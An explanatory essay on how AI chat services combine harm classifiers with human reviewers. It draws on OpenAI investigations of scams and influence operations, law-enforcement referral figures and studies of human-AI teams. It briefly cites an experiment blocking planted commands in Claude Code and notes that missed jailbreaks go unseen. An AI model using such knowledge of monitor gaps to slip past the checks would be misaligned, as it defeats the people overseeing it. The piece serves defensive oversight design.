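In a large service, people can read only a small part of the traffic, so they do the most good on cases that need more than a quick decision, such as investigations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that promised Indonesian men dates with women who didn't exist. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages and get technical help with a fake dating site. Few of these requests would look alarming alone. But the same group of accounts also produced daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment, and in isolated cases users asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

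Human investigators can use clues that are harmless in themselves, which a classifier that scores text for harm is not designed to flag. Another group of accounts wrote emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The users typed in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland office hours. OpenAI's investigators concluded that the users were probably on the mainland.

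In a third case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. OpenAI used these reports and public web pages to uncover an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The refusal prevented one harmful output, but finding the wider operation required an investigation.

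The harm such investigations prevent is harder to estimate. OpenAI's evidence about the scams comes mainly from what the scammers typed, and the company could not verify their claims about victims or earnings.

Investigators can also improve the software by finding new kinds of abuse. OpenAI's team noticed that many scams follow the same sequence: a cold contact, a message meant to stir strong emotion, then a demand for money. Once such a pattern is described, developers can write it into a classifier's rules and generate training examples.

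It is probably too strong to say that software "cannot" do this work. A capable model can also compare accounts and search the web, and Anthropic's self-assessment method found large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. People will likely keep the final decision even if models do most of the investigating, because someone has to be accountable for cutting off a customer or sending the police to a house.

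The decision to call the police depends on intent, which is often unclear from a single message. OpenAI reported more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but that count is hard to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company left out the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests, the totals for earlier quarters, and the number of users or conversations behind the referrals. At the low estimate of 129 million ChatGPT conversations a day, 200 referrals would be about one for every 60 million conversations that quarter. That could mean that real threats are extremely rare, that the software misses most of them, or that reviewers apply a very strict standard.

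OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and has linked to news reports of two cases. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators lacked part of the context they needed to judge his intent.

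Two cases aren't enough to show how often referrals are right. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many cases reviewers considered, how many referrals the police found credible, and how many users later committed violence without having been referred. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans.

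### The same 14 reviewers, with a classifier

In the example service, the 14 reviewers find about 180 times as many harmful conversations when a classifier chooses what they read. From a random sample, they recognise about 0.4 harmful conversations a day. From the classifier's 4,090 daily flags, they confirm 72, which is 80% of the 90 harmful conversations the classifier catches. To find 72 a day by reading at random, the operator would need 2,500 reviewers on duty.

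The service still fails to confirm 28 harmful conversations a day, because the classifier misses 10 and the reviewers wrongly dismiss 18. The team has time to read another 950 conversations a day. If it read random conversations that the classifier had not flagged, it would find a harmful one about every four months. If a second reviewer instead reread 950 of the dismissed flags, and made mistakes independently of the first, the team would find three or four more harmful conversations every day.

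Some of that time should also go to checking the conversations that the first reviewers marked as harmful. At a 2% false-positive rate there would be 152 of these, including 80 harmless ones, and a second reading would take only two and a half hours. The operator could then match the severity of its response to the number of checks behind it:

| Who has marked the conversation | Harmful | Harmless | A suitable response |
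|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 90 | about 4,000 | Withhold the answer |
| Classifier and one reviewer | 72 | 80 | Suspend the account for a while |
| Classifier and two reviewers | 58 | about 2 | Ban the user, or consider a referral |

Withholding an answer is a mild response and has to happen within seconds, so software can do it alone. A ban or a police visit does much more damage to an innocent person and can usually wait for two people to agree. An operator that required a reviewer's agreement even to withhold an answer would stop 72 harmful conversations instead of 90 and make everyone in the queue wait.

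OpenAI has moved towards a similar division. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such chats, though police referrals still go through people.

The second reading also makes appeals manageable. Suppose half of the users who lose their accounts appeal, and each appeal takes a reviewer 15 minutes. If the operator banned everyone the classifier flagged, appeals would need about 85 reviewers. If it banned only users whom two reviewers had marked, appeals would take about seven and a half hours a day, a little more than one reviewer's reading time. A person who had no part in the first decision should hear the appeal. Appeals can correct only wrongful bans, because nobody appeals when a harmful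 conversation gets through.

The operator can also train the classifier on reviewers' decisions, provided they are accurate. After one reading, more than half of the conversations marked as harmful would be harmless, and training on those labels might teach the classifier to flag even more murder mysteries. After two readings, about 97% of the labels would be right. But the labels still wouldn't include the 10 harmful conversations that the classifier misses each day, so the operator has to find examples of those elsewhere, such as in user reports, investigations, or tests by people it pays to attack the system.

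### Chains, parallel checks and shared mistakes

The classifier and reviewers form a chain, because a conversation has to pass the first check to reach the second. If r₁ and r₂ are the recall of the two checks, and their mistakes are independent, the chain's recall is

r₁ × r₂ = 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

Adding a check to a chain therefore never increases recall. It reduces false alarms, because a harmless conversation now has to fool both checks.

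Two checks can instead work in parallel, so that each sees everything and either can raise the alarm. They miss a harmful conversation only if both miss it:

1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) = 1 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 98%

For the example service, a parallel human check would mean hiring 2,778 reviewers to read all the traffic alongside the classifier. Together, the reviewers and the classifier would wrongly flag about 24,000 harmless conversations a day. A parallel check makes more sense in a small service, such as a hospital's internal assistant, where people can read everything.

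A large service can run its parallel checks before human review. If an account-level monitor caught half of the harmful conversations that the classifier missed, 95 harmful conversations a day would reach the reviewers, who would confirm 76. This works only if the reviewers have time to read the false alarms that the monitor adds.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse two rules for combining a doctor's diagnosis with an AI's. Requiring both to agree may beat a doctor alone when the disease is rare, because it reduces false alarms. Acting on either opinion can be better when the disease is common. They start by assuming that, once we know whether the patient is ill, the doctor's answer doesn't help predict the AI's. They describe this as an idealised case in which neither has seen the other's answer. A reviewer of flagged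 items, by contrast, always knows that the software found something suspicious.

When people and software tend to make the same mistakes, using both in parallel catches less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands in Claude Code, adding human testers to the classifier raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. With independent mistakes, the share would have risen to about 90.5%, so the testers added less than half of the expected gain.

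In a chain, the most damaging errors are false alarms that the classifier and the reviewer share. The classifier may flag a short story because it contains a realistic threat, and the reviewer may wrongly confirm the flag for the same reason. If reviewers wrongly marked 7% of the harmless flags instead of 2%, the second row of the table would contain 280 harmless conversations, and the third about 20.

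In a chain, shared misses can raise recall above 72%, because the classifier has already missed some of the conversations that reviewers would have missed. But they also hide failures from the operator. If users discuss a crime in slang that neither the classifier nor the reviewers understand, those conversations don't appear in the queue or its statistics. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of that slang would be more useful than another team with the same background as the first.

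People add most when they have relevant information that the software lacks. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a formula that predicts very well who will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula's prediction for that person. Campagner and colleagues use "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly spots the algorithm's error, and describe these cases as relatively uncommon. A chat reviewer might similarly know about an earlier investigation into the same user, or a news report about a new drug.

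### Do people and AI do better together?

Campagner and colleagues define synergy as a combination that is right more often than either the person or the AI alone. The example service shows synergy by this definition. The classifier alone makes about 4,010 mistakes a day, counting misses and false alarms, and reviewers who read everything without the classifier make about 20,000. The classifier and one reviewer working in sequence make 108.

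But a service that marked nothing would make only 100 mistakes, one for each harmful conversation. When harm is this rare, the number of mistakes is a poor measure of safety, so an operator has to look at recall and false alarms separately.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on human–AI teams. It measured performance differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread of results within a group. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports their breakdown by whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

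The same three researchers have since built a version that AI agents update as new studies appear. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them different from the 2024 set, and finds much the same pattern:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

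People usually do better with AI help, but the combination often does worse than a good AI alone. If a classifier is better than a human reviewer at judging some type of conversation, a reviewer who can overrule it may dismiss more correct flags than false ones. Campagner and colleagues found a related problem, which they call the dominance trap, in seven clinical case studies. Doctors became less likely to correct the AI when it was much stronger than they were.

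The average loss is not a reason for a chat service to drop its reviewers. In many of these experiments, the person and the AI were answering the same question. Teams did better when they divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. A chat service already does this when software searches a million conversations and people look into the intent behind a few thousand. Even where people would do better alone, they could not realistically read every conversation.

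The link between divided work and better results could have another cause, because the researchers compared different experiments and did not assign teams to one arrangement or the other. Results also varied greatly from study to study. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each step of the automated process. The analysis excluded simple classifiers, so the 2024 results, which mostly concern older kinds of AI, may better reflect how a moderation queue works.

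Breast-cancer screening offers stronger evidence, because a large Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

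This is a good model for using software to decide where people should spend their time. It is less helpful for judging whether people add anything to good software, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. A radiologist also looked at every scan in both groups, whereas nobody reads the 99.6% of conversations that the example service's classifier doesn't flag.

Chat review is also harder in other ways. Radiologists train for years to recognise one disease, and tumours don't adapt to avoid detection. Doctors also learn about many of the cancers they missed, because the patients become ill and return. An operator may never learn of a jailbreak its classifier missed, so it can't easily run the same kind of trial on its own reviewers.
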